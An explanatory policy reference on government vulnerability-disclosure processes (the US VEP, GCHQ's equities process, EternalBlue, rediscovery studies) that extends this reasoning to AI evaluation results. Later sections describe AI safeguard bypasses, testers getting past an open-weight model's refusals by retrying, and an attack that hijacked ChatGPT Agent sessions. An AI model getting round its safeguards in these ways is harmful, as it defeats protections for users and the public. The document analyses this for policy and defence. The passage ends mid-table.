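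The two countries differ more in who decides. If GCHQ had found the Gatepost flaw, the case would have started with the Equities Technical Panel, a group of experts from the intelligence agencies. If the panel can't agree, the case goes to the Equity Board, as Bailiwick Express reported. The board includes other departments "as required", and its chair is a senior civil servant, usually from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that helps the public and businesses defend themselves. The head of the NCSC chairs the Equities Oversight Committee, which sits above the board, checks that the process is working and can take on cases that the board passes up. In exceptional cases, the head of the NCSC can take the case to the director of GCHQ and then to the foreign secretary, as SecurityWeek noted.

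Britain thus has defenders chair its process, whereas the American charter makes the NSA as a whole the secretariat. The British arrangement should help a case like Gatepost. Ian Levy, then the NCSC's technical director, told reporters that a flaw like the one behind WannaCry would "almost certainly" have been disclosed under the British process, because attackers could easily turn it into a program that spreads by itself.

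The NCSC, which defends British networks, is part of GCHQ, an intelligence agency, and SecurityWeek cited a parliamentary committee's finding of "unresolved tensions" in that arrangement. Other British departments have no fixed place in the process. The American Treasury hears about every flaw that enters the VEP and can vote on it, while its British counterpart takes part only if someone decides that it should. Cybersecurity Tech Accord, an industry group, objected in *The UK government publishes a vulnerability equities process* that the British decision-makers seem to come almost exclusively from the intelligence community. The group wanted seats for industry and nongovernmental organizations, which the American process doesn't offer either.

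GCHQ reviews its decisions within twelve months, or sooner if new evidence emerges, according to ITPro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber threats from global community*. Its published account gives no deadlines comparable to the American ones of one, five and seven business days for the earlier steps. GCHQ can exempt flaws that a partner country has already put through a similar process before sharing them, as well as flaws in products that the maker no longer supports and so wouldn't fix. Canada's signals intelligence agency, CSE, also has a technical panel and reviews its decisions at least every twelve months, and its framework adds an option to postpone disclosure while releasing the flaw would put Canadians at greater risk.

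Britain allows more outside scrutiny of these decisions than the United States does. The investigatory powers commissioner, a senior judge, began overseeing the process at the request of GCHQ's director, and inspectors from the commissioner's office (IPCO) made their first two visits in 2019. They found careful, evidence-based decisions about individual flaws, but IPCO questioned how far GCHQ was assessing the combined risk of those decisions over time. Many individually reasonable decisions to keep flaws secret may together leave a country badly exposed, and a process that considers one flaw at a time, as the American one also does, can easily miss this. The American charter provides for an annual report, which may go to Congress, but not for an outside inspector.

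### Changes since publication

In late 2026, the 2017 charter was still the public basis of the American Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). The White House abolished the post of cybersecurity coordinator, whose holder was supposed to direct the VEP, in May 2018, but the charter allows an equivalent official to take over. In September 2026, Healey and Daniel described the VEP as still in operation and argued that it has to change because AI will soon cause far more vulnerabilities to be found. A board that meets once a month and discusses flaws one by one could struggle to keep up.

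Executive Order 14409 called for a clearinghouse to help get software flaws fixed, and the White House launched it on July 14, 2026, under the name Gold Eagle (Mayer Brown, 2026). Gold Eagle doesn't replace the VEP, since the order leaves the NSA free to withhold flaws from the clearinghouse.

Britain's one documented change came on December 8, 2022, when regulations gave the commissioner's oversight a basis in law, so it no longer depends on an invitation from GCHQ. The duty was still in place when IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) listed it among the tasks the commissioner had taken on since 2017 without extra money. GCHQ's panels and its default appear unchanged since it announced them in 2018.

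## What the record of the vulnerabilities process shows

Under the 2017 charter, American agencies should disclose a flaw unless they have an overriding reason to withhold it. Outsiders can hardly check whether agencies follow this rule, because nearly all the decisions are secret. The public has a percentage from 2015, a count for one fiscal year, and a few cases that came to light through a theft or an agency's own announcement.

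### The disclosure figures

In a 2015 infographic, *Discovering IT Problems, Developing Solutions, Sharing Expertise*, the NSA said that it had "historically" released more than 91 percent of the vulnerabilities it discovered. Vendors had already fixed some of the others, and the NSA withheld the rest for national security reasons, according to Nextgov's *NSA chief says agency discloses '91 percent' of zero day bugs* (2015).

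TechNewsWorld's *NSA Keeps Some Security Bugs Under Its Hat* pointed out that the 91 percent figure covers only flaws that went through the agency's internal review. A flaw that skipped the review, perhaps because a seller's contract forbade disclosure, presumably wouldn't count as either disclosed or withheld. The figure also doesn't show when the NSA disclosed each flaw. The Japan Times (2015) reported that, according to current and former officials, the agency often used flaws in its own attacks before telling the makers. The agency could exploit a flaw for five years, disclose it once the target had changed software, and still count it among the 91 percent.

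A percentage also counts every flaw equally. Suppose an agency finds 100 flaws, discloses 91 that crash obscure programs, and withholds nine that give access to any Windows computer. If it had instead disclosed the Windows flaws and withheld nine trivial ones, its disclosure rate would still be 91 percent, but the public would be far safer.

A count didn't appear until the last weeks of the Biden administration, when Senator Ron Wyden published a one-page document he had received from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* gives a total of 39 vulnerabilities disclosed through the process in fiscal 2023. Of these, 29 were new submissions and ten were flaws from earlier years that the agencies had reconsidered.

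The published count of 39 disclosed flaws doesn't show whether agencies favor disclosure, because the document omits how many flaws they kept secret. If the NSA's old disclosure rate still held, the agencies would have reviewed about 32 new flaws, disclosed 29 and kept three secret. If they had instead kept 29 secret, the disclosure rate would have been 50 percent and the published count would still be 39.

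The board had previously voted to keep each of the ten reconsidered flaws. If the agencies kept only three flaws a year, they would have needed more than three years to build up a stock of ten, and would then have had to release the whole stock at once. It seems likelier that some of the ten were quite old, or that the agencies kept more than three a year in earlier years.

Katie Moussouris, a former Microsoft security strategist who runs the firm Luta Security, drew another inference in Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*. Each time the board had reviewed these ten flaws before, it must have concluded that the risk hadn't grown enough to disclose them, but something changed in 2023. If the government had caught foreign hackers using the same flaws, that would be valuable evidence about how long such secrets last, but the appendix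 gives no reasons for the disclosures.

It also lists the number of disclosed flaws that makers later patched as "unknown", because the intelligence agencies don't collect that information. This is odd, since the charter requires the agency that reports a flaw to follow up with the maker.

Congress required these reports in a December 2019 law, and the intelligence office was supposed to publish appendices going back to 2018. When Zero Day examined the fiscal 2023 appendix, it was the only one the office had released, and no count for a later year appears to have come out since. The intelligence committees of Congress receive a classified version that also includes the number of flaws agencies submitted and the number they excluded from review, so members can work out a rate. A Wyden aide said the public still couldn't tell how often the spying agencies outvoted the defensive ones, or how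 many decisions resulted from an appeal.

Jason Healey of Columbia University described the 90 percent figure as a dial that a White House uses to set how much it prefers defense to offense. He could easily imagine the Trump administration reversing the default, so that agencies kept flaws unless they had a reason to disclose them. Without newer figures, nobody outside government can tell whether that has happened.

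### EternalBlue

Of the flaws the government has kept secret, the public knows most about the one behind EternalBlue, an NSA hacking tool. The tool exploited the way Windows computers share files over a network and let an attacker take over a machine without the user clicking on anything. The Washington Post's Ellen Nakashima and Craig Timberg reported in May 2017 that the NSA had used it for more than five years. Former employees told them that it brought in an extraordinary amount of intelligence. Officials decided to keep the flaw secret after discussing, according to the former employees, whether it was so dangerous that they should tell Microsoft.

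In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers announced that it had stolen NSA hacking tools, and in January 2017 it offered a set of Windows tools for sale. The public still doesn't know how the group got them. Once the NSA learned of the theft, it warned Microsoft. The company postponed its February updates and released a fix on March 14. On April 14 the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, one of the stolen tools, for anyone to download.

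On May 12 a program called WannaCry began using EternalBlue to spread between computers, locking files and demanding payment. It hit more than 200,000 machines in about 150 countries and forced English hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea. NotPetya followed on June 27. Russian military hackers planted it in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program, and it spread from there into multinational companies, partly using EternalBlue. The White House estimated the damage at more than $10 billion.

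The timing of Microsoft's fix complicates the common argument that these attacks prove the NSA should have told Microsoft at the start. Microsoft released the fix 59 days before WannaCry and 105 days before NotPetya, so neither attack used a zero-day. The victims hadn't installed the update, or they ran old versions of Windows for which Microsoft released a free fix only after WannaCry had begun. NotPetya also stole passwords from the memory of infected machines, which let it reach computers that did have the update. Attackers might have breached many of the same organizations through some other known flaw.

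Earlier disclosure would still have helped. If the NSA had told Microsoft in 2012, users would have had five years to update instead of two months, and many would have bought newer computers in that time. The attackers would also have had to build their own tool instead of using the one the Shadow Brokers gave away. A patch shows a skilled person where the flaw was, but it is hard to turn that knowledge into a tool that works reliably on thousands of different machines.

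The case is weaker evidence against the interagency process. Michael Daniel told Zero Day that between 2010 and 2013 only the NSA reviewed flaws, and that it did so internally. If the NSA kept this flaw for five years, as reported, it probably first chose to do so in that period, when no other agency had a say. It isn't publicly known whether the full board ever considered the flaw.

The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that a Chinese hacking group had been using a version of NSA tools since March 2016, five months before the Shadow Brokers appeared. One of the Windows flaws the group exploited was closely related to the one behind EternalBlue, and Microsoft fixed both in the same update a year later. Symantec thought the group might have built its tool after observing an NSA attack. If so, the NSA revealed the flaw by using it, before the victims had a patch to install.

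### The FBI's iPhone tool

The iPhone tool that the FBI bought in the San Bernardino case never went through review because the bureau hadn't bought the technical details. Senator Dianne Feinstein later put the price at $900,000. In April 2016, the FBI said it couldn't submit the method. That same month, it disclosed a different flaw to Apple through the VEP, and Apple said its newer software already had the fix. The bureau could thus point to a disclosure that gave up very little, while the valuable method stayed out of the process.

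The method didn't last long anyway. The Washington Post reported in 2021 that a small Australian firm, Azimuth Security, had built the tool, starting from a flaw in Mozilla code that Apple also used. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, found the flaw itself and fixed it a month or two after the FBI got into the phone.

### How often someone else finds the same flaw

Rediscovery was quick in the Mozilla case, but EternalBlue's flaw apparently went unreported for more than five years. In 2017 two groups of researchers tried to measure how quickly flaws are usually rediscovered.

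*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation study by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, used rare data on 207 exploits (working tools that take advantage of a flaw) built by a private research group between 2002 and 2016 to check whether the underlying flaws had since become public. In a typical year, outsiders found and published about 5.7 percent of the flaws that were still secret. The flaws stayed secret for an average of 6.9 years after the group found them. A quarter lasted less than a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years.

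For *Taking Stock*, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris collected more than 4,300 severe flaws from the records of the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android phone system and the encryption library OpenSSL. They had no access to anyone's secret stock of flaws. Software projects usually note when two people report the same bug, so the researchers counted those duplicates and found that between 15 and 20 percent of flaws had a second independent discoverer within a year. For Android, the share was already close to 14 percent after 60 days.

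| | RAND | Herr, Schneier and Morris |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 207 exploits from one private group | More than 4,300 reported flaws in four widely used products |
| What counts as rediscovery | The flaw becomes public | A second person reports the same flaw |
| Rate in a year | About 5.7 percent | 15 to 20 percent |
| What it misses | Anyone who finds the flaw and keeps quiet | Anyone who finds the flaw and keeps quiet, and anyone who finds it after the fix |

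If a government kept 100 flaws secret for a year, others would find about six of them at the first rate and 15 to 20 at the second. Much of the gap comes from the kinds of flaws each team studied. People who report bugs for reward money often run similar automated tools on the same few popular programs, so they tend to find the same flaws. A firm that sells exploits loses its investment when somebody else finds the flaw, so it has good reason to look where others don't. The flaws in the RAND data are probably closer to those an intelligence agency would keep, although they come from a single group that may not be typical.

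The RAND rate is probably also too low, because a foreign spy agency that found one of the 207 flaws would have kept it secret, and the researchers would have counted the flaw as undiscovered. Officials deciding whether to keep a flaw secret should fear this kind of rediscovery most, but neither study could observe it. Herr and his coauthors estimated that rediscovered NSA flaws might account for up to a third of the zero-days that defenders catch in use each year, but they had to guess the size of the NSA's stock.

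### Critics of the process

Ari Schwartz and Rob Knake, who had both worked on cybersecurity at the White House, thought the process was sound in principle but badly set up. In a June 2016 paper for Harvard's Belfer Center, they proposed that the president put it into an executive order, publish the criteria, require regular reviews of the flaws that agencies kept secret, and move the secretariat from the NSA to the Department of Homeland Security. The 2017 charter adopted much of this, including the published criteria and yearly reviews, but kept the secretariat at the NSA. There is a practical case for this, since the NSA finds many of the flaws and has people who understand them, but it is also the agency with the most to lose from disclosure. Five days after WannaCry began, two senators introduced the PATCH Act, which would have written the process into law and made Homeland Security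 its chair, but Congress never passed it.

Dave Aitel, formerly of the NSA, and Matt Tait, formerly of GCHQ, objected to the whole process. Their August 2016 Lawfare essay, *Everything You Know About the Vulnerability Equities Process Is Wrong*, argued that officials underestimate the harm disclosure does to intelligence operations. An operation may depend on several flaws that hackers have chained together and tested for months, so disclosing one can ruin the others. A patch can also expose past spying. Once the maker describes the flaw, a foreign ministry can search its stored network traffic for signs of the attack and discover who was inside its systems, and for how long. This is a serious problem for the compromise of using a flaw briefly and then disclosing it, which Daniel had listed among the options in 2014.

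Aitel and Tait also doubted that disclosure achieves much, given how many flaws remain. Whether they are right depends on how common flaws are, as Dan Geer, a security expert at the CIA's investment firm In-Q-Tel, had explained in a 2014 speech. If a program contains only a handful of serious flaws, each fix makes it noticeably safer and attackers may eventually run out, but if it contains thousands, one fix makes almost no difference. Nobody had good evidence either way at the time. EternalBlue suggests that Aitel and Tait were partly wrong, because some flaws are so much more damaging than others that fixing one of them matters however many remain.

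When the 2010 process became public, civil liberties groups objected that only government agencies had a vote and that no independent body oversaw it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation later criticized the 2017 charter's exemption for flaws covered by a nondisclosure agreement. The government argues that some sellers and foreign partners wouldn't share what they have without such agreements. Agencies must still report exempt flaws to the board's chair and tell the other members how many there are.

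This exemption looks worse given why sellers ask for secrecy. Zero Day explains that a seller needs a nondisclosure agreement when it wants to sell the same flaw to other customers. Officials don't have to estimate the chance that someone else will learn of such a flaw, because the seller is free to tell other buyers. The process therefore exempts some of the flaws with the strongest case for disclosure.

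Moussouris questioned whether the board can judge risk at all. She said that even Microsoft finds it hard to tell how many medical devices and banking machines contain a given piece of its code, because other companies build it into their own products. A government board with a written description and five days to respond is unlikely to do better.

### AI models that find flaws in bulk

The 2017 studies measured how often people find the same flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic announced the model Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing, an effort to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers with similar models could exploit them. According to Anthropic, by late May reviewers had confirmed 1,587 of the flaws the model reported in open-source programs, about nine in ten of those they had checked, and rated 1,094 as high or critical severity. One flaw, in wolfSSL, an encryption library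 on billions of devices, would have let an attacker forge the certificates websites use to prove their identity.

By November 2, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects, about 130 times as many as the American government disclosed through the VEP in fiscal 2023. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI-based vulnerability research, found from public records that the number of vulnerabilities disclosed across all sources more than doubled in 2026. Few of those records name the tool used to find a vulnerability, so the share due to AI remains uncertain.

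Rediscovery seems to have risen sharply in at least some software. The maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers, used to get two or three security reports a week. By the spring of 2026 they were getting five to ten a day, most of them correct. Willy Tarreau, a longtime maintainer quoted in Willison (2026), said that they now received duplicate reports from different people every day, which had never happened before. Another maintainer, Greg KH (2026), wrote on a security mailing list that duplicates arrived within the few days it takes to fix a bug.

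Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained in May of "enormous duplication due to different people finding the same things with the same tools", as Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* reported. In a message that Tom's Hardware quoted, Torvalds wrote that bugs found with AI are "pretty much by definition not secret". The project responded to the duplication by changing its rules, and people should now report these bugs publicly and directly to the developers instead of to the private security list.

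Other evidence points the opposite way. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (David, 2026) tested three other models on six tasks corresponding to flaws Mythos had found, giving each model the exact files to search and three tries at each task. Only six of the 54 attempts found the right flaw. GPT-5.5 made five of these six finds, all on the same two tasks, so repeated tries didn't help it with the other four. The models often settled early on another plausible flaw in the same file. VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploits, examined Anthropic's public ledger five months into Project Glasswing and found only two of the 2,736 entries marked as duplicates.

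The ledger is weak evidence because it includes a duplicate only if somebody notices and records it. The experiment is better evidence, but a determined attacker would make far more than three attempts, and stronger models have appeared since. Rediscovery probably varies even more now than it did in 2017. Where many people use similar models on the same popular code, a flaw may stay secret for only days. Flaws that only the best model can find may stay hidden until another model as good comes out.

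Under the RAND rate, an agency with a stock of secret flaws could expect to lose a few each year at unpredictable times. But a new model might find a large part of the stock in the same month, including flaws that people had failed to find in years of searching. The VEP's yearly review of each kept flaw would then be much too slow.

Ofonagoro (2026), in *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On*, argues that if AI helps software makers remove flaws faster than spies can find replacements, the remaining flaws become more valuable to the agencies that hold them. Officials would then take a greater risk by keeping each flaw and lose more by giving it up.

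Disclosure also does less good when makers can't keep up. Of the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic had disclosed by November, it knew of patches for 629, or about 12 percent. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure. A maker that hears about a dangerous flaw can at least move it to the front of the queue, even if an official who wanted to keep the flaw secret could argue that the maker wouldn't get to it for months.

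The numbers are also relevant to Geer's question. Thousands of flaws were confirmed in software that experts had examined for years, which suggests that serious flaws were common, as Aitel and Tait supposed. Whether they stay common depends on how fast software makers fix old flaws and how many new ones they introduce.

### The clearinghouse and the VEP

The American government responded to this flood with Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse that Executive Order 14409 called for. The Treasury Department houses it, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Companies and researchers take part voluntarily. Their reports go into VINCE, a platform at Carnegie Mellon University, where software and analysts remove duplicates, check which flaws are real and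 decide which are most urgent. The platform then passes the reports to the makers of the affected products. Gold Eagle supplements existing disclosure programs, as the law firm Wiley noted in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026).

No published rule connects Gold Eagle, which exists to get flaws fixed, with the VEP, which decides whether the government should let them be fixed. The text of the order in the Federal Register never mentions the VEP. This could cause trouble in a case like that of Gatepost, the invented remote-login program from the account of the charter. If a bank found the Gatepost flaw with an AI model and reported it to Gold Eagle, Gold Eagle could pass it straight to the maker under the charter's exemption for researchers' reports. If the NSA found the same flaw with its own copy of a model, it would send the flaw to the VEP and wouldn't have to tell Gold Eagle.

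Both could happen in the same week, and the review board might then spend a month debating whether to keep secret a flaw that the Treasury's own clearinghouse had already sent to Gatepost's maker. The Treasury has a seat on the board and might notice, but only if the right people there talked to each other. This scenario is plausible because CPO Magazine notes that the NSA and CISA have reportedly used Mythos to look for weaknesses in government code and networks. In Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), Moussouris said that coordinating the agencies' own scanning would be a more "realistic win" for Gold Eagle than coordinating everyone else's.

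The VEP exempts flaws that the maker already knows about. That mattered little when makers fixed most reported flaws within weeks, but the backlog is growing. Thousands of reported flaws may now be waiting for a patch at any one time, and an agency that learned of one could exploit it without asking the board. The order required the Treasury to consult the NSA's director when setting up the clearinghouse, but no public document settles whether the NSA's hackers may look through the reports. Companies might stop sending reports if they suspected that the hackers had access.

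The reports are also worth stealing. Moussouris called a central store of unpatched flaws "a juicy target for adversaries", and warned that the Carnegie Mellon team can't afford enough analysts, so reports could sit for weeks or months. Microsoft released a fix a month before the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, but if thieves stole the reports in VINCE, hundreds of software makers might have to write their fixes after the attacks had started.

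## How far the reasoning about vulnerabilities carries over

A government that withholds an evaluation result from an AI developer takes a similar risk to an agency that keeps a software flaw secret. The similarity depends on which part of the result it withholds. A software flaw a model discovers during a test is an ordinary flaw, so the reasoning behind the VEP applies to it directly. A safeguard bypass is like a flaw in most ways that matter, but a score is much less like one.

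### Fixing a flaw and fencing off an ability

When a software maker corrects a mistake that left its product open to attack, the attack stops working and honest users usually lose nothing. A model's ability to hack is mostly not a mistake, because it draws on the same coding skill that customers pay for. A developer probably couldn't remove it without making the model a worse programmer. The developer can instead restrict the ability with trained refusals, filters, or limits on who may use the model.

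UK AISI found that the safeguards on every system it tested could be bypassed in some way, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards 'improving' but still 'vulnerable', report finds* (2025). Safeguards also block people with legitimate uses. When Hugging Face investigated the breach by OpenAI's models, guardrails kept leading American models from helping, so it used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 instead, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026). A developer that learned of a dangerous capability might tighten its safeguards and block more defenders, which fixing a software flaw seldom does.

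A bypass is closer to a software flaw because it is a specific failure in something the developer built. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) say in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a bypass once they learn of it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and UK AISI have also suggested that bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report problems, could help with bypasses as they do with software, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. Correcting the code removes a particular software flaw, but the fix for a bypass may be less complete, because a model that has learned to refuse one version of a request may still answer a reworded one.

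### How fast a repair reaches users

After software makers release a patch, people take time to install it, and attackers can meanwhile use the patch to find the flaw. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) puts the average time to fix a known flaw in the software sector at about 63 days. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reported that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 had built working attacks from Firefox fixes that were public but hadn't yet reached users. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

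A hosted model runs only on the developer's servers, so a repair reaches every user at once. Attackers can probe a new filter, but they can't download the old and new versions to compare them. After CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on a computer, OpenAI deployed fixes within one business day, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. The flaws could let an attacker take over a user's session and impersonate the user, and CAISI's attack worked about half the time. Part of that attack relied on conventional software errors, which are quicker to fix than a model's behavior. Retraining a model to resist a bypass could take much longer than a day.

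The VEP charter treats slow updating as a possible reason to withhold a vulnerability, but this is hardly a concern with hosted models, because a fix reaches every user as soon as the developer makes it. In a simulation by Landolt and colleagues, attackers often reverse-engineered patches when about 11 percent of users received the fix each week, which matches the 63-day average. They stopped once that share passed about 45 percent.

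### Models that nobody can recall

The developer of an open-weight model loses this advantage when it publishes the model's files. Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.3, acknowledged that it wouldn't be able to control how people modified or used the model after release, Axios reported. Strong safeguards don't solve the problem. In its assessment of GLM-5.2, NIST noted that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards however robust they are. It can take very little effort. When the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some hacking tasks, UK AISI's testers simply tried again a few times, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

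A result is therefore useful to such a developer mainly before it publishes the weights. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish the weights by July 27. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on July 23, which left Moonshot four days to act on it. If UK AISI and CAISI had found something alarming and withheld it from Moonshot until August, the company could have used it only to improve its next model.

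### Who else can find the same thing

A software maker usually doesn't know that a secret flaw exists or where to look for it. An AI developer has the whole model, knows roughly what governments test for, and runs similar tests itself. It may already know a score that the government is withholding, in which case withholding it makes no difference.

But the same model can get very different scores on the same test. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes how GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, at first exploited 5 percent of the memory errors in one set of tasks. When other testers gave it better tools and a better working procedure, it exploited 71 percent on the first attempt and all of them with several attempts.

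A larger token budget can have a similar effect. Lyptus Research tested GPT-5.3 Codex on hacking tasks, measured by how long they would take a person. The Decoder reported that the length of task the model could handle rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when its budget was raised from two million tokens to ten million. A developer that tested with the smaller budget could honestly believe that its model was much weaker than the government knew it to be. In that case, the government would really be keeping its elicitation method secret.

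Attackers can benefit from a model's abilities without knowing its evaluation scores, since they can try the model themselves. Other companies also build models with the same abilities. AISI found that two leading open-weight models were about as good at hacking as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier, and Epoch AI put the lag at six to seven months in October 2026. A hacking ability that only one closed model has today will therefore probably be available for anyone to download within a year, whereas a software flaw can stay hidden in one program for years.

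### Scores that may be wrong

Officials can check an exploit by running it against the program and seeing whether it works. An evaluation score needs more interpretation because it is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

Small samples add to the uncertainty. Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts at UK AISI's simulated network attack. The 95 percent confidence interval for its true success rate is about 7 to 65 percent, so the model might already have been above a threshold of 50 percent.

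Results can also differ between tests. Kimi K3 completed the same network attack once in ten attempts, but in another test of 41 tasks it never produced the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The strongest models did so on an average of 20 tasks. UK AISI and CAISI based their estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability on those 41 tasks alone, and gave it a wider margin of error than the other models' scores.

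Officials therefore need the developer's corrections to a score much more than they need a maker's help to confirm a software flaw.

### When to use a secret

Two formal models of secret flaws help to explain what a government gains by waiting. In Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, the owner of a secret way into a computer system has to decide when to use it, knowing that each use may give it away. Their model has these variables:

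- Persistence (P) is the chance that the secret still works next year if the owner doesn't use it now.
- Stealth (S) is the chance that it still works next year if the owner does use it now.
- The stakes (s) are what the owner could gain from using it this year. The owner knows this year's stakes, but knows only how likely various stakes are in later years.
- The threshold (T) is the lowest level of stakes at which the owner will use it.
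- The discount rate (w) is the value today of a gain worth 1 next year, typically about 0.9.

Let p be the chance that the stakes reach the threshold in a given year, and G the average gain when they do. The value of the secret, V, is then:

V = pG / [(1 − wP) + pw(P − S)]

Suppose the stakes each year are the roll of a die, P is 0.8 and S is 0.4. The best threshold is then 3. An owner who acts on a roll of 3 or more does so in two years out of three (p = 2/3) and gains 4.5 on average each time, so V is 3 / 0.52, or about 5.8. Acting on every roll gives about 5.5, and waiting for a 6 gives only 2.9.

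High stealth favors early use, because the owner can use the secret again. High persistence favors waiting, because the secret will probably still be there when something important happens. Rare but very large stakes also favor waiting. If the six faces of the die represent stakes of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the best threshold in the example rises from the third face to the fourth.

Axelrod and Iliev conclude that when more people search for flaws, persistence falls and owners should use their secrets sooner. By their figures, if stealth is always half of persistence, a fall in persistence from 0.9 to 0.3 cuts the secret's value from 6.5 to about 4.1, and the best policy becomes to use it at once, however low the stakes. They thought persistence was close to 1 for flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, because only 3 to 5 percent were found by someone else within three years. AI-assisted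 searching has probably made that estimate much too high for popular software.

By the same logic, secrets about AI models probably lose their value quickly. A bypass for a popular hosted model probably has low persistence, since many people are looking for one. It may also have low stealth, because the developer can read the requests that use it. But the mathematical model behind this reasoning leaves out harm to the owner's own citizens and the option of telling the software's maker. It can therefore help an agency estimate a secret's value, but not judge whether disclosing the secret would be better for the country.

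### When to give a secret up

An economic model of the VEP, published in 2017, adds those costs. It assumes that the government will eventually disclose a flaw and models when it should do so. Let B(T) be the total benefit of keeping the flaw secret until time T, and C(T) the total expected harm from other people exploiting it in that time. The government should disclose at the T that maximizes B(T) − C(T). If harm accumulates faster than benefit from the start, it should disclose immediately.

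For example, suppose that secrecy brings a benefit of 2 every month, while the expected harm is 0.5 in the first month and grows by 0.5 each month as more people search. The two are equal in month four, and the government should disclose then. By that point, secrecy has brought a net benefit of 3. If the government waits a full year, the total benefit will be 24 and the total expected harm will be 39.

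The researchers took the influences on benefit and harm from the questions Michael Daniel published in 2014. How widely people use the software affects both, because a popular program gives the government more targets and exposes more of its own citizens. In the model, disclosure comes later when the government needs the intelligence more, and sooner when someone else is more likely to rediscover the flaw. The researchers had no data for the model, so it can't produce a date for disclosing a real flaw. They suggested that officials could still use a rough estimate to decide how soon to review a flaw again, and that they should overestimate harms and underestimate benefits, in line with the stated bias toward disclosure.

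The researchers applied the model to EternalBlue, the NSA tool behind WannaCry, and saw three possible explanations for the long delay in disclosure. The NSA might have judged the timing correctly because the intelligence was worth the damage, though the researchers thought this unlikely. It might have left out the risk of a leak. Or it might have considered the right factors but misjudged them, for example by expecting people to patch sooner than they did.

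In the 2017 model, the government discloses a flaw later if the maker can patch it quickly, because the maker can limit the damage if someone else finds it. Fast repairs are a weaker reason to withhold a bypass for a hosted model. The developer might be able to fix it within days, but only after somebody notices criminals using it. The government usually can't see the requests, and the developer, who can, doesn't know what to look for. A fix also comes too late if the first criminal to use the bypass gets what he needs from a single conversation.

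Withholding an evaluation result can also suddenly become more harmful when a model is released. The number of people who can use the model goes from a few to millions, so the expected harm from an unrepaired bypass rises the same day.

Landolt and colleagues studied release dates with a model in which a lab can give defenders a new AI system before attackers get it. When both sides received better systems together, attacks became more frequent and defenders were hardly better off, but a head start for defenders helped. For the step from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the best head start was 24 weeks in the case with two software flaws. That number is shaky because the inputs were guesses by GPT-5.1 playing five security experts. But a developer needs to know how capable its model is to choose a sensible head start, so withholding a score could lead it to choose one that is too short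 or none at all.

### A break-even rule

A simpler rule makes it easier to compare flaws with evaluation results. It is this reference's own illustration, and no government is known to use it. A government should withhold something for a year only if:

b > r × h × m

Here b is the value to the government of a year's secrecy, and r is the chance that others get the same thing within that year, by rediscovery or theft. If they do, h is the resulting harm, and m is the share of it the developer could prevent if the government told it. For an ordinary flaw, the developer is the maker of the software. Both b and h must be measured in the same unit, such as millions of dollars.

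The rule includes m, the share of the harm the developer could prevent, because telling the developer helps only to the extent that it can act. If others are 20 percent likely to find a flaw and would use it to do 200 units of harm, the expected harm is 40 units. If the developer could prevent half of that, disclosure prevents 20 units of expected harm, which is the figure to compare with b.

For a software flaw with b = 10, h = 200 and m = 0.5, the right-hand side is r × 100, so the two sides are equal when r is 10 percent. At lower values of r, the benefit of secrecy exceeds the harm that disclosure would prevent.

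The two published estimates of rediscovery fall on opposite sides of this threshold. Ablon and Bogart, who studied a private group's exploits, found a yearly rate of about 5.7 percent. At that rate disclosure would save 5.7, less than the 10 that secrecy is worth, so the government should keep the flaw secret. Herr, Schneier and Morris, who counted duplicate bug reports, found 15 to 20 percent. Disclosure would then save 15 to 20, so the government should tell the maker.

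Theft can also change the answer. Suppose the lower rediscovery rate is right, but there is a separate 5 percent chance each year that someone steals the flaw from the government, as the Shadow Brokers did with EternalBlue. The chance that the flaw is rediscovered, stolen or both in a given year is then about 10.4 percent, just enough to favor disclosure.

### The rule applied to evaluation results

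The table keeps b at 10 and h at 200 to isolate the effects of r and m, though the real values of b and h would differ from case to case. The values of r and m for the three evaluation results are rough guesses, since nobody has published yearly rediscovery rates for them.

| What the government withholds | m | Break-even r | Likely r | What the rule favors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software flaw | 0.5 | 10 percent | 5.7 percent, or 15 to 20 percent | Depends on the study |
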